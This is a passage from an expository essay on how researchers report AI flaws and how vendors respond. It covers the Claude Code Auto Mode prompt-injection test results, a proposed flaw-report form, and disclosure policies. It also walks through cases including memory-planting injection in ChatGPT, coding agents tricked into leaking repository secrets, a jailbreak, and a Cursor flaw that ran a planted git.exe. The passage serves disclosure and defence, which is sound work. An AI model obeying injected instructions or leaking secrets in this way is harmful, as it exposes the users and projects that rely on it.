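Nineteen days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that one targeted attack had success rates of 60 to 80% against Opus 5 in the same mode. He described his sample as small, and according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tried three variants five times each.

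Luck can't explain the gap. Four successes in five attempts suggest a true rate of at least 28%. If the 720 failures were independent attempts at the same thing, they would suggest a rate no higher than 0.4%.

The commissioned test measured the average success rate of a fixed collection of attacks, whereas Rehberger measured how often one attack worked after he had designed it for this target. If his attack had been a 73rd scenario and had succeeded eight times in ten, the average would have risen only from 0 to 1.1%. Both figures can therefore be correct, but a real attacker would use only the attack that works.

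Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test made only ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. An attack that works about a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. And if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all similar attacks, as many as 4% of those attacks could work every time, and the sample would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

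The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This made the attacks new to every model in the comparison, but the test then measured how well old attacks carry over to newer models. Even without permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. With so few successes to prevent, the test could hardly show how much protection Auto Mode added.

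Results for the only rival in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on its settings. In the company's coding agent, Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked the model's actions, and 19.03% succeeded when it had full access. Attack success rates also differed between tasks where the agent received text and tasks where it worked from browser screenshots. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tool, so the test left out safeguards that both companies build into theirs.

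The products were changing too. Anthropic adds in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before, which could change the results. Anthropic had also improved Auto Mode's classifier after Apollo Research, a safety company, spent two weeks looking for attacks that it missed. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. If an outsider had reported one of the missed attacks just before the update, there is roughly an even chance that they could not have demonstrated it afterwards.

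Rehberger's 15 runs are too few to establish a rate, but they are good evidence that a determined attacker could get past Auto Mode. The Next Web quotes him calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which seems about right. He published his method but opened the test site only to approved addresses, so anyone repeating the test would have to rebuild the site. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the commissioned test either. Rehberger noted that it did not seem to have a published name that others could look up.

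Readers who could not run either test had to rely on cues such as the reporter's reputation. After the announcement, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, said he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. When Rehberger's post appeared, Willison introduced him as one of the most credible researchers in the field and repeated the 80% figure, but left out the 60% figure and the number of runs. Rehberger's record was a good reason to take the post seriously, but five attempts were too few to give a precise percentage.

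Willison later added a correction after a reader pointed out that Rehberger's attack was not a prompt injection in the classic sense, because the model never obeyed instructions from the attacker. The figures from the commissioned test may therefore not cover attacks like Rehberger's. Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed, an answer that does not dispute his results or his honesty.

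### The standard flaw report

The confusion over Auto Mode arose partly because short summaries left out the number of attempts, the settings and how the testers had chosen their attacks. A standard form could keep these details together. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed one in their 2025 position paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* to make flaws easier to submit, reproduce and triage. They also suggested ways to protect reporters legally and pass reports between companies.

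The table lists the fields from Longpre and Appel's summary of the proposal, with invented entries. In this example, Ana has noticed that a ferry company's booking assistant sometimes confuses the day and the month.

| Field | Ana's entry | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| System | Booking assistant on the company's website, signed out, language set to British English. The site does not show a version. | Whether its analyst is using the same product and settings |
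| Timestamps | 100 test conversations on 3 December 2026, from 18:05 to 20:10 UTC | Its own logs, and any updates since then |
| Description | The assistant sometimes reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April and quotes the fare for the wrong day. | Very little without the other fields |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new conversation, ask the price of the 9 am crossing on 03/04, and read the date in the answer. | Whether the wrong date appears |
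| Frequency | Wrong date in 11 of 50 conversations. No wrong dates in 50 more that gave the date as "3 April". | Whether its own count is compatible with these |
| Policy violated | The company's help page, which promises British date order | The wording of the help page |
| Tags for setting priorities | Wrong information; no attacker needed; no known harm | Complaints and refund requests about wrong dates |

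The steps matter most, because an analyst can follow them without knowing who Ana is. If the company keeps logs, it can use the timestamps to check her screenshots against what the assistant wrote, even if an update has since removed the fault. Ana gives a frequency instead of words such as "often" or "consistently", which a confident writer may use more freely than a careful one. The frequency also lets the analyst work out how many attempts to make. Ana also cites a published rule, which gives the company something to judge besides how alarmed she sounds.

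Fluent writing and alarming claims can still sway readers in the description and the tags. In the frequency field, Ana chose to include 50 conversations with the date written out. These are useful because they suggest that the number format causes the mistake, so an engineer knows where to look.

The online form in *FLARE-AI* extends the 2025 proposal. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters who say the flaw involves such material are directed to the proper authorities instead, because possessing or sending the evidence can be illegal.

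The 49 experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted disagreed about how long a reporting form should be. Reporters wanted a short form, and recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Existing forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Recipients also said it was critical to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, yet only two of the 12 systems include a question about this.

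In trial sessions, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. Some of them wanted an "unknown" option, which the designers then added. The option is useful because a reporter who has to name a version may guess, and a wrong guess sends the analyst to the wrong system. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to faster triage or more reporting.

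A completed form can also make a report seem credible before anyone has tested its claim. A language model can fill in 30 fields as easily as it can write a tidy paragraph, and a made-up "11 of 50" looks just like a real one. The form helps only if someone who receives the report runs the steps or checks the logs.

### What the reporter sends and what the reviewer records

A reporter without a reputation should send the exact text of the request and everything before it in the conversation, along with the settings and time of each attempt. The report should include attempts in which the flaw did not appear. If Ana attaches all 50 of her conversations, the 39 in which nothing went wrong make the other 11 easier to believe, and the company can compare both kinds with its logs. She should repeat a few attempts just before sending the report, in case the system has changed, and from a second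 account, in case her own is unusual. She can check whether her written steps are complete by asking a friend to follow them without help. If she doesn't know something, such as the version, she should say so.

She can also work out how many attempts the analyst should make. She found 11 wrong dates in 50 conversations, a rate of 22%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 13%. At that rate, the analyst would need 22 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no wrong dates below 5%, so she might ask for at least that many.

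Before closing a report as not reproducible, the reviewer should record:

- the product, version, settings and accounts used, with the date of the test
- the number of attempts and what happened in each
- the chance of seeing nothing in that many attempts if the reporter's rate is right
- any differences from the reporter's steps, and any updates since the reporter's timestamps
- whether anybody looked for the original conversations in the logs, and what they found

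Most of this fits into a short reply to the reporter. The ferry company might write that its analyst asked Ana's question 22 times on 5 December, from four accounts in the mobile app, and got the right date each time. It could add that 22 correct answers in a row would happen less than 1% of the time at the error rate she reported, and that it has not checked the logs. Ana could then say that she had used the website, and ask the company to look up the conversations from 3 December.

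## Deciding whether a confirmed behaviour counts as a flaw

Suppose the ferry company looks up Ana's 50 conversations in its logs and finds the wrong date in 11 of them, just as she wrote. It now has no reason to doubt her, but it may still reject the report on the grounds that chatbots make mistakes and customers can check the date before they pay.

Disbelief is one explanation for why recipients turn away AI reports. The main alternative is that, as in this case, the recipient accepts that the system behaves as described but decides that the behaviour is expected, harmless or impossible to fix. Another 50 conversations would not help Ana, because she and the company disagree about what counts as a flaw.

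### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each company's policy. They recorded policy changes up to August 2025.

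The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). The share was 8% among companies that develop their own large models and 68% among those selling data science platforms. About 40% of all the companies paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than an email address.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The others might still accept a report about AI under their general rules, but a reporter can't tell from the policy whether they will. Cursor's policy, for example, didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one that let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

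In policies that mention AI, whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends heavily on the kind of problem. A jailbreak is a request worded to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Kind of problem | Mentions in policies | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Model extraction, or copying a company's model | 10 | 9 (90%) |
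| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 (14%) |

These percentages leave out the many companies that never mention the problem, and they are based on small numbers of companies. If one more company accepted jailbreaks, that rate would rise by nine points.

The categories also overlap, so a reporter's choice of words can have some influence on the outcome even if the analyst would believe any version of the report. When Ana's oddly worded request made the file assistant quote a stranger's document, she could have called it a jailbreak, a prompt injection or unauthorised access to another customer's data. No policy in the study excludes unauthorised access. Piao and colleagues found that companies most readily accept problems described by the security property that was broken, and more often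 exclude those described by a fashionable name or by later consequences. Ana should therefore start with whose data leaked and then explain the method.

### Companies that invite, overlook or exclude AI reports

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles and called 46 of them proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged reports about AI and explained what they wanted. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or problems to their ordinary rules with little explanation. The other eight, which then included OpenAI and GitHub, sent people with AI issues to a separate form or address and did not pay for those reports.

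The largest group, 115 companies, did not mention AI. Forty-nine of them used bounty platforms whose submission forms offer AI categories, so a reporter could select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company wanted such reports.

The researchers labelled the remaining 103 companies restrictive, which makes deliberate refusal look more common than it was. Ninety-six had no channel for outside reports, and many of these may be young firms that had not yet considered one. Only seven explicitly excluded AI. Tripadvisor, the travel site, declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the bank Nubank said that reports about its language-model applications were "temporarily" out of scope.

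An AI application often runs on another company's model, which can also leave a true report unresolved. The application's maker may say only the model's developer can change the behaviour, and the developer may say the application used the model badly. Both could be sincere. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports or tell reporters which model they use and where to write.

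### The reasons companies give

Some companies explain in their policies why they exclude a problem. The table shows how many give each reason, and whether a reporter could do anything about it.

| Reason | Companies | Example | Could better evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" | Yes, if it shows harm to somebody |
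| Expected behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" | Rarely |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes what "cannot consistently be reproduced" | Yes |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts some risk as "a security/usability trade-off" | Sometimes |
| No direct fix | 2 | OpenAI says model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly" | No |

Only the complaint about reproduction concerns whether the behaviour happens as described, and even a true report can fail the reproduction requirement if the flaw is intermittent. A company that asks for demonstrated impact usually accepts that the behaviour happens but doubts its consequences, so the reporter's credibility may still count.

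"Expected" is the most ambiguous of these words because it can mean that the company foresaw the behaviour or that it wanted it. Language model developers foresee hallucinations but don't want them, so a user who reports one has still found a problem.

### The case for narrow definitions

A security team's usual job is to stop one person from harming another through the company's product. Somebody who tricks a chatbot into swearing at them has harmed nobody else. Google gives this as a reason for rejecting jailbreak reports, saying that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. Its earlier guidance (Google, 2023) also excludes harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow, such as getting a dangerous answer that is available online. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

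Repair is also harder. A programmer can remove a fault by correcting a line of code, but no single line makes a language model hallucinate. Training may make false answers rarer, but it isn't guaranteed to eliminate them and may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Google says that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". If a company already knows about a general weakness, its engineers may learn nothing from the thousandth example of it.

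Paying for every example would also encourage people to produce them in bulk. Suppose a company offered $100 for each harmful answer, and one reworded request in a hundred produced one. Somebody with a script could send 10,000 requests and claim $10,000 in an afternoon. Paying only the first reporter would not solve this, because the company would have to argue about whether each new wording was a new flaw.

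The fear of being flooded with reports is realistic. Google has temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty because automated submissions, many of them invalid, rose sharply (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The reports to Google concerned open-source software, not jailbreaks, but a team that can't keep up with reports about code has little reason to ask for more about chatbots being rude.

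These arguments are strong for some exclusions and weak for others. The point about the user's own session doesn't cover a person who gets a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, because the people in danger may never have used the chatbot. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but runs private campaigns on biological risks. The point also doesn't cover an assistant that gives dangerous advice on drug doses, where the user hasn't tricked the assistant and may be the one who gets hurt.

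The lack of a complete repair is also a poor reason to do nothing. Piao and colleagues took the phrase in their title from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, and they cite it as an example of the reasoning companies use to exclude harmful content. In those rules, Google says that abuse risks are often part of a useful feature, so the feature needs protections against large-scale misuse, and it accepts reports of such risks. Google's sentence therefore explains why it would add a safeguard instead of removing the feature, and isn't by itself a reason to refuse a report.

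Companies can limit floods of reports without excluding a whole subject by paying for methods instead of individual answers. One policy quoted in the study focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw directly harms users and the company could take specific steps to fix it.

### The case against letting vendors define the flaw

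A company that calls a behaviour expected can avoid the cost of fixing it, even if the person making the decision is sincere. The Register's opinion piece *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) accuses AI companies of promoting AI as a defence against attacks and then describing flaws in their own AI as intended behaviour.

Its most troubling example concerns the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to other software. Researchers said a weakness in the design put up to 200,000 servers at risk and repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix it at the source. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of the design, although it agreed that the design "does not represent a secure default". By then, the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, included ten high- or critical-severity entries for individual tools and agents using the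 protocol.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave the design alone, since changing a widely used standard can break software that depends on it. But if the researchers are right, that decision left many developers to deal separately with a danger that Anthropic could have reduced for all of them.

The scope figures partly support the critics. Companies nearly always accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property, and seldom accept reports of hallucinations, which mostly inconvenience or harm other people. OpenAI's safety bounty likewise covers outputs that reveal the company's proprietary information. However, every company whose policy mentions unauthorised data access accepts reports of it, which protects customers. Companies also don't generally pay less for in-scope AI flaws than for traditional ones. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws,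 20 used their normal prices, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Self-interest could explain the pattern, but so could security teams' preference for problems they know how to test and fix.

The exclusions poorly match the harms that reach the public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, involving 47 of the companies up to the end of 2024. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of all the companies accepted reports about such content. Some large companies gave much attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), but these made up less than 10% of incidents.

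The researchers say content problems dominate public incidents, which slightly overstates a 41% share. The database also relies heavily on the media. A chatbot that slanders a politician makes the news, but a data leak that a company quietly fixes may never become public. Incident counts also don't measure how much harm each incident did. Still, the figures make it hard to treat harmful content as a minor exception.

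Piao and colleagues recommend a separate channel for safety problems, monitoring of trends, and enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They do not ask companies to start paying for every toxic or false answer. Their approach would address much of the objection about floods of reports, because a company could count thousands of similar complaints without sending each one to a security analyst or deciding what to pay for it.

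### Whisper Leak

In some refused cases, the reporters were well known. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), by two Microsoft researchers, showed that someone watching a person's encrypted exchanges with a chatbot could often tell whether the person was asking about a chosen topic, without being able to read the words. For 17 of the 28 models tested, the researchers projected that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the conversations on that topic with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it.

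The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. They sent technical descriptions and gave demonstrations to those who asked. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft itself had introduced defences. Other providers declined to, and several never answered repeated messages. The paper reports that 28 providers were notified, but this may be a count of models, since the 28 models tested came from only 11 hosts.

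Lack of reputation can't explain these refusals, because the reporters worked for one of the world's largest software companies, and its security response centre helped them contact the other providers. The paper doesn't name the providers that declined or quote their reasons. Some may have had good reason to think the risk was small. The attack was nearly perfect against Mistral's models but much less effective against Google's and Amazon's, and even Microsoft rated the severity as moderate. The providers that didn't answer are harder to classify, because outsiders don't know whether anyone read the message.

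The case also weakens the argument that companies should set aside problems they can't fully fix. In the researchers' tests, three defences reduced a score for the attack's success only from about 98% to between 93% and 95%, but McDonald and Bar Or judged that the defence OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted probably left no practical risk from current methods. They were assessing their own employer's repair, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Even so, four companies found useful ways to address a weakness that comes from how chatbots normally deliver their answers.

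An earlier disclosure went worse. Piao and colleagues recount that Nicholas Boucher and colleagues reported a weakness affecting several companies' language-processing models and received little response. Most of the providers did not introduce a fix at the time. Boucher and the security researcher Ross Anderson discuss the episode in *Talking Trojan* (2022). The companies may not have believed the report, or they may have had nobody responsible for reports of this kind. Few disclosure policies mentioned AI before 2023.

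### Three bounties and no public advisories

Refusing to pay for a report, refusing to repair the flaw and failing to warn users are separate decisions. Three companies' responses to one finding show that a company can make one of these decisions without making the others.

In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the security researcher Aonan Guan describes how outsiders could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that ran inside GitHub's automation service. The attacks could make the agents reveal secret keys belonging to the projects that used them. Guan found the problem in Anthropic's agent, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the other two.

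| Company | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, added a partial defence and warned users in its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report and credited five researchers |
| GitHub | $500 | First closed the report as Informative, then reopened it and called the problem a known "architectural limitation" |

Anthropic clearly believed Guan. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the company asked him whether his method could expose more sensitive data, and he showed that it could. Anthropic then raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It still paid the smallest of the three bounties and told him that the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

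The amount may reflect how the company classified the report. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 offers a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation. The policy came six months after the payment, so the match could be a coincidence. If Anthropic was already applying a similar rule, it treated a critical finding as a reason to improve its documentation.

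This position has some merit, because a company can reasonably sell a tool for use under limited conditions, provided that users know those conditions. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from its automation when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code, so the danger was greatest for projects that had relaxed this setting. Anthropic now tells users in its documentation to use the tool only on trusted contributions.

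But many users may not have known. None of the three companies published a security advisory or created a CVE entry, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* also criticises this omission. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still running vulnerable versions and might never find out. A public advisory can reach people who installed the tool months ago and don't go back to read a new paragraph in the documentation. Users need a warning even more when a company believes it can't fully fix a weakness.

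### How the rules stood in 2026

A report that OpenAI refused in 2025 might have earned a reward a year later. The company previously offered only an unpaid route for reporting many problems with its models. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, including harmful actions by its agents. Its security and safety teams can pass reports to each other if someone chooses the wrong programme. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November the company raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

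Anthropic (2026) also changed its reporting channels, closing its older disclosure programme to new reports in a May 2026 notice and directing people to its bounty. The bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but give a separate email address for them. Anthropic also states in the rules that it is working on a broad fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code. It still welcomes reports of new ones, but will probably close them as duplicates if the fix covers them. It could therefore label a true finding a duplicate even if nobody else had described it.

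Google apparently doesn't reward reports of an attack technique alone, but may reward them when the technique harms someone else. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the AI programme launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. But heise online's *Google* lists among the qualifying bugs prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. Reporters had reason to be confused, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google managers admitting that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear".

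Similarly, under Microsoft's bounty rules in late 2024, prompt injections that affected only the attacker typically earned nothing. By June 2026, Microsoft had a severity guide specifically for AI systems, which its analysts use for triage along with an assessment of how easy a flaw is to exploit.

All four companies treat an attack on another user more seriously than an unwanted answer in the attacker's own conversation. Their agreement makes it less likely that any one company invented the distinction to dismiss an awkward report, but it doesn't prove that the distinction is right, because all four have similar costs to avoid.

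### Would a famous laboratory have been refused?

When a company refuses a report as out of scope, one can test whether disbelief played a part by asking if the company would have refused the same report under the same clause from a famous laboratory. If it would have, the sender's credibility did not cause the refusal; otherwise, the clause was not the whole reason.

The test is easy to apply when the clause is clear. Under Anthropic's rules, a report that Claude invented a legal case is out of scope whether it comes from Ana or from Google DeepMind. The laboratory might still have an advantage, because somebody at Anthropic might read its email sooner or telephone to discuss the problem. So Ana should compare what happens after the two reports are refused, as well as how they are labelled. If the staff who handle the unpaid channel ignore her report but investigate a similar one from the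 laboratory, reputation has still affected the outcome.

Vague clauses make the test harder. OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm" in some reports about its agents, and Priceline pays for AI flaws that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". An analyst has to decide what is plausible or meaningful, and a respected name may sway that decision, much as economics referees rated the same data more highly when a Nobel laureate's name was on the paper. The company would then be applying a real rule more strictly to lesser-known reporters.

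Outsiders usually can't send a company the same report twice under different names, but the reporter can check whether the clause existed before the report and whether it covers what happened. The reporter can also look at what changes the company's mind. GitHub first told Guan that his finding was a known issue and that it had been unable to reproduce it. The first statement suggests that GitHub considered the finding out of scope, and the second that it doubted the finding. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had tried to prevent this behaviour, and the company reopened the report. Since he had supplied new evidence and no new rule, the original refusal probably wasn't about scope alone.

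Ana can ask the ferry company, "If you saw the wrong date every time you tried, would you accept this report?" If the company says yes, she should send better evidence. If it says no, she can stop collecting screenshots and ask who is responsible for wrong fares.

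## When a report is refused: appeal, intermediaries and publication

A refused report sometimes succeeds later, and what changed in the meantime can show why it was refused. Suppose the ferry company ignores Ana but repairs its booking assistant a week after a university forwards her text word for word. The flaw and the evidence are the same, so the sender's standing probably made the difference. If the company acts only after Ana sends a better demonstration, it may have doubted that the flaw was real or serious. If it acts only after a newspaper prints the story, it may have believed her all along but decided that further delay would be too damaging.

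Real cases are rarely this clean. The messenger, the proof and the publicity often change together, and companies seldom say which of them mattered.

### ChatGPT's memory: the proof changed

ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. In May 2024 Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that an outsider could use prompt injection to plant false memories. According to the timeline in his Embrace The Red blog post, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue, not a security one. In June he sent a full demonstration in which the attack kept leaking the user's data beyond a single chat session. OpenAI fixed the problem in September, and he presented the attack at a conference on September 20.

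The same person sent both reports, and he kept the data theft private until OpenAI had fixed it, so neither the source nor publicity about the theft explains why OpenAI acted on the second report. The proof could explain it, but the second report also contained a more serious claim. A false memory is a nuisance to the user, whereas a leak lets a stranger read private conversations, which security teams nearly always accept as a flaw. TechSpot writes that OpenAI "brushed him off" the first time, but the company's stated reason suggests that it believed him and put the finding in the wrong category, or at least one he disagreed with.

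### A ChatGPT jailbreak: the messenger changed

SC Media reports that David Kuszmar discovered a jailbreak of ChatGPT-4o in November 2024 and tried to contact OpenAI directly, without success. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the company referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that handles its bug bounty. He eventually went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports to the companies concerned and publishes notes on flaws. CERT/CC published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), on 30 January.

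CERT/CC published a second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on 25 April. It covers methods that worked on several companies' products and credits Kuszmar with reporting one of them. According to CERT/CC, various affected companies had made statements and altered their services.

CERT/CC may have succeeded where an unknown reporter had failed because it is respected, but there are other possible explanations. Sending somebody to Bugcrowd is not a judgement on their claim, and OpenAI may have had nobody whose job was to answer emails about jailbreaks. CERT/CC also has working contacts at many companies and can publish, so a company that hears from it faces the prospect of publicity as well as a new messenger.

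### Three cases in which the publicity changed

Pedro José Pereira Vieito found in 2024 that any other program on a Mac could read the conversations the ChatGPT app stored there, and he reported this through Bugcrowd. Moonlock's *ChatGPT for macOS allowed any malware to access your chats* recounts that OpenAI answered that the report was "Not Applicable" because an attacker would need physical access to the computer. Vieito disagreed and described the problem on social media, with a small program that displayed the stored chats. After the news site The Verge asked OpenAI about it, the company released an update that encrypted them.

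OpenAI's reason was wrong, because malicious software can read a file without anyone touching the computer. The analyst may have misread the claim. A demonstration might have corrected the mistake in private, so it is hard to say how much of the reversal was due to the publicity and how much to the program.

In January 2025 a researcher named Flesch published code that could make OpenAI's servers flood a website with connection attempts. He complained that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft, which owned the servers, had reacted to his reports. But CyberScoop says he found the flaw that month and created his public page on 10 January, so the companies had ten days at most to respond. A report can easily wait that long in a queue without anyone having refused it. OpenAI disabled the vulnerable function after he published the code.

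Shane Jones's dispute with Microsoft lasted longer. Jones, a software engineering manager there, spent months testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He warned Microsoft in December 2023 about violent and sexual pictures, according to Windows Central. In one example he gave, quoted by WHDH, the harmless request "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman.

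Microsoft told him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. He also posted a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. By his account, reported in Fortune (2024), Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he remove the letter, and he reluctantly complied. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he says that he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused.

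The television network CNBC produced similar images itself, and two days after its first story it reported that Microsoft had begun to block some of the requests involved. Jones's findings and position had not changed since December, but CNBC had added an independent test and a large audience.

The earlier refusal seems to have reflected a disagreement about the remedy and who was responsible for it rather than disbelief, since Microsoft could have checked Jones's report in a few minutes by entering the same requests. Referring him to OpenAI, which had built the model, made some sense. But Jones pointed out that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems when people used the same model there, so Microsoft could apparently have added similar ones.

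### Seven months at Cursor

The best-documented of these disputes is between Mindgard and the maker of Cursor, an AI coding tool. When a programmer opened a project folder on Windows, Cursor looked for Git, a common tool for tracking code changes, and its search included the folder itself. If a stranger had put a malicious program named git.exe there, Cursor ran it without asking. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which opened repeatedly while the project was open.

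The dates below come mainly from Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, The Hacker News (2026) and Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard writes to Cursor's published security address |
| Mid-January 2026 | Cursor's security chief explains that an automatic invitation to its private HackerOne programme failed. Mindgard submits the report there, and the programme closes it the next day as Informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objects, HackerOne reopens the report and reproduces the flaw |
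| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that it has delivered the details to Cursor |
| February to April | Mindgard asks for updates and gets no answer |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes the full details |
| 15 July | Cursor says that the report was out of scope and that it should have told Mindgard so sooner |
| August | Cursor announces that it has changed the behaviour and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

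In January Mindgard's objection got the report reopened, and a test then confirmed the flaw. Nobody had grounds to doubt it after that, so the months of silence were not a judgement about credibility. Mindgard's author, Aaron Portnoy, was not an unknown either, having once run the Zero Day Initiative, a large programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors. Cursor could also handle such reports when it chose to. On 13 February it published an advisory for another Git-related flaw, found by a different company, and credited the finder.

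Publication seems to have caused the second reversal, but the dates leave some doubt. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Cursor patched the flaw just before Mindgard published. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer on Cursor's forum cites press reports in which a spokesperson dated the patch to 13 July. But Cursor didn't name a patched version in its 15 July statement or when The Hacker News asked. Mindgard last tested a version from April, so Portnoy could have missed a recent patch. If Cursor did patch the flaw before publication, it may have done so because it knew publication was coming, or for an unrelated reason.

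The publicity prompted an explanation from Cursor, which argued that customers decide which folders to open and that those who handle untrusted ones can turn on a restricted mode called Workspace Trust. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that programmers open unfamiliar projects every day precisely to inspect them, and that the restricted mode was off by default and disabled the AI features people had bought the editor for. Other makers of Git tools had already accepted responsibility for fixing the same weakness, and in August Cursor did too.

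The company never accepted that the report belonged in its bounty program, but it could fix the flaw anyway. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another Cursor flaw that the company fixed in three days before closing the report as Informative.

The security company Cymulate reported almost the same weakness in tools from four vendors. GitHub paid a bounty but lowered the severity, Google agreed the finding was valid, OpenAI closed the report as Not Applicable, and Cursor closed it as Informative. None had released a fix by 4 June 2026, according to The Hacker News. Because the reporter was the same and the flaw nearly identical, the different labels must largely reflect the vendors' rules and the people applying them.

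### Gender Shades

Auditors can also publish without first having a report refused, and see how companies respond. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested commercial software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. Their 1,270 photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they labelled each face by skin type.

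They tested Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in the spring of 2017, told the companies the results before publication, and presented the results in February 2018. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three services again, and also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. Their follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), gives the error rates from this second test.

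| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
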